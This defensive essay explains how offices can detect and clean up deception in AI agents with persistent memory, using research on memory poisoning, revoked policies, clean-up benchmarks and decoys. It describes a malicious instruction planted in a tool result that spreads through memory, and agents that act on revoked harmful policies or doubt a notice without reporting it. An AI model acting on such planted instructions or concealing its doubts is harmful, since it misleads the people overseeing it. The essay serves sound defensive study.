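Agents have something similar to a burn notice. Many memory systems keep an outdated record but mark it as revoked, so people can still see what the agent once knew. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems with both a revoked policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and its replacement. Nine models then had to choose an action using whatever the memory system returned.

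Two systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only with a non-default setting. Agents acted on the revoked policy in 43.1% of trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text they received showed which policy was superseded. When software removed revoked records before the agent read anything, no agent took the harmful action in 1,620 trials.

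That filter removes only records that have been marked. When the researchers supplied the new policy as ordinary text that contradicted the old one, three of the five systems stored both and marked neither. The filter also misses conclusions that an agent has already drawn. In another test, an agent acted on the revoked policy and the researchers saved its decision as a new record. The filter removed the policy but left the decision, and agents on later tasks took the harmful action 72–83% of the time. The rate was 8–13% when the memory system chose what to keep, because it discarded most of these records.

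A second agent was a poor check on the first. When the first agent chose the harmful action, a reviewer with the same memory and no filter also chose it 96.3% of the time.

Shen and colleagues' tests involved no adversary, only an organisation's own old rules. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to a single tool result during an agent's first task and measured the effect on later tasks. With instructions tuned to each of five memory systems, the attack affected at least one later task in 30–71% of runs on GPT-5.6 Luna. The malicious material also spread to other memory entries. In 37–63% of the later tasks in which the memory system returned such material, at least some of it came from entries that the system had written or rewritten since the first task. Deleting the original entry would have left those entries in place.

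Filling the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation beforehand weakened the attack, but it still reached later tasks on four of the five systems. The planted text was an instruction, so the figures may not apply to false evidence. False evidence, such as a note that a port closes berths without warning, looks more like the information a memory system is meant to keep.

### How well agents can clean their memory

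Agents can usually remove malicious entries from their memory, but they often delete good ones too. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of model, agent program and memory system. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then gave each affected agent a neutral clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry. On average, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of these cases, kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

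With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents achieved both aims 93.3% of the time in one agent program and 24.0% in another. An office therefore can't rely on a published figure for its memory system and has to rehearse a clean-up itself.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for memory operations, reports a test with 30 planted entries and the score

*H*(*E*, *U*) × *R*

where *E* measures how much of the malicious material a procedure removes, *U* how much useful memory it keeps, and *R* how well it stops the material from coming back. *H* is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either quantity is zero, so wiping the memory scores no better than doing nothing. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. But no automatic procedure, short of destroying good memories, could remove a malicious instruction embedded in a legitimate memory from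 a trusted source. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person.

The forged closure notice poses a similar problem, because it came from a page the office had good reason to trust. Deleting every note based on that page would also remove months of accurate ones. The office should delete by date as well as by source, starting from the earliest time the intruder could have altered the page.

To find what else depended on the notice, software needs a record of what the model had read when it wrote each entry. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, treat everything in the model's input at that moment as a possible influence. Their aim is to erase private data, but the tracing problem is the same. The rule is safe, but it catches many harmless entries. If an entry draws on *f* sources and someone removes a random share *p* of all sources, the entry survives with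 a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of sources are removed, an entry drawn from four sources has a 96% chance of surviving, and one drawn from 100 has a 37% chance. In experiments, removing 1% of messages erased 73.0% of entries when the model wrote long summaries that also drew on older summaries, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The model's accuracy on questions about the conversations was restored after it rewrote the lost entries from the surviving material.

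An office that wants to be able to clean up after a deception should therefore have its agent write short notes from few sources, and start recording those sources before anything goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that condensing memories can destroy the record of sources that a clean-up needs.

### A procedure for the office

1. **Stop pending actions.** Software suspends every action that rests on the port's page. For a false closure this means cancelling the hold, because freezing everything would give the adversary the delay he wanted.
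2. **Keep the evidence.** The office saves the page as the agent received it, along with the agent's notes, messages and tool calls, before anyone deletes anything. The copies belong somewhere the agent can't search, or it may read the forgery again.
3. **Revoke the bad reports.** Software withholds them from every agent that uses the memory, including any that review the first agent's work.
4. **Trace what followed.** Staff follow the recorded links from the notice to notes, summaries, decisions and messages to outsiders.
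5. **Remove or redo.** *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, revokes beliefs that came from a bad record and sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from sound sources. It reverses the actions that it can and lists the rest for attention. An officer should reconsider each affected shipment on the true facts, since a delay that began with a forged notice may be right for another reason, such as a storm.
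6. **Warn the others.** The office tells the port, its own other agents and any other office whose agents read the page.

The last step also needs protection, because an adversary who could forge a burn notice could discredit an accurate source, such as the position feed that exposed the false closure. Only named staff should be able to issue burn notices, and only over an authenticated channel. An agent that reads one in an ordinary email should treat it as an unconfirmed claim.

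The procedure also can't retract information that has left the system. If the agent told a freight company on Monday that the berth was closed, someone has to phone the company to correct this, and the company may already have told others.

### Honeytokens and decoys

The response begins only once somebody has noticed the deception. One way to notice it is to plant a honeytoken, an item with no legitimate use, so that any use of it reveals an intruder or a misled agent. The office might add an unused email address to the agent's contacts, or leave a fake password in a shared folder. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send its data to everyone in its contacts, the message to the unused address raises an alarm.

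An alarm is more informative if it depends on an action that no task requires. The software in *AgentLSD* checks that its decoy web addresses don't coincide with real ones, so an agent never needs a decoy to complete its task. In an office, an agent looking for a supplier's telephone number may open every file in a folder, including the decoy. An alarm triggered by sending a message to the unused address or trying the false password is therefore more informative than one triggered by opening the file.

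A hit on a decoy proves little more than contact. *AgentLSD* treats hits as evidence that an agent engaged with a decoy, not that the agent believed it. A curious employee or a backup program can also trigger a decoy. But because innocent contact is rare, staff can investigate every hit, which they can't do with a detector that scans all incoming text.

An untouched decoy is weaker evidence than a touched one, because an adversary who learns which items are decoys can avoid them. Ordinary honeytokens are also almost useless against false evidence, since an agent that believes the closure notice touches only real shipments. The office could instead invent an urgent shipment to a rarely used berth and mention it in only one channel. If a closure notice for that berth then appeared, someone reading the channel might have posted it. If real closures occur in 2% of weeks, one such notice could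 easily be a coincidence, but notices in both of two separate trials would happen by chance only 0.04% of the time. Staff would have to keep the invented shipment out of the agent's own planning data and away from honest suppliers who might act on it.

Decoys can also mislead an intruder's AI agent. In *AgentLSD*, the agents played the attacker, and the decoys mostly slowed them down. The delay helps a defender mainly because contact with a decoy can also raise an alarm. Relying on decoys to stop an attack would be unwise, because a real attacker could warn its agent in one sentence to expect them.

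### Logs, replay and the missing analyst

The WMD Commission (2005) interviewed hundreds of experts and reviewed thousands of documents to investigate the Iraq failure. Even so, the officers who said they had warned about Curveball and the leaders who didn't remember the warnings never agreed on what had happened. An office that keeps a full log of an agent's activity can see within minutes what the agent read, when it read it and what it did next.

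The office can also rerun the decision by giving a copy of the agent the same inputs without the forged notice and checking whether the ship sails. Nobody can do this with a human commander, who can't forget what he has read. As in testing, the office should run each version many times. Ameur and colleagues found that even moving the same model to a different processor changed a few answers.

Bad information can also be recalled faster from AI agents than from human analysts. The 2002 burn notice depended on each analyst remembering it while writing, whereas a change to a shared memory can reach every agent the next time it reads. In the test by Shen and colleagues with several agents, filtering every agent's reads eliminated the harmful actions. Filtering only some agents' reads would leave the others exposed.

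The office may have nobody to start the inquiry. The Joint Chiefs' procedure can start with an analyst who senses that something is wrong, but only if the analyst tells someone. A model may rate a notice as doubtful and act on it anyway, and nobody will hear of its doubts unless the office has given it a way to report them. Adding a reporting channel is easy, and an agent has no career to risk by using it, but getting staff to read the reports is harder.

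Software might also detect doubt that the agent doesn't report. In *AgentLSD*, two of the three models examined wrote much more reasoning than their average, up to nearly twice as much, when they first requested a decoy. An alarm based on such a jump is worth trying, but difficult tasks that involve no deception would probably set it off too.

The people who used to read the port's notices will stop once the agent does it for them, and after a year none of them will know what a normal notice looks like. If one officer still read ten notices a week, the office would keep that knowledge.
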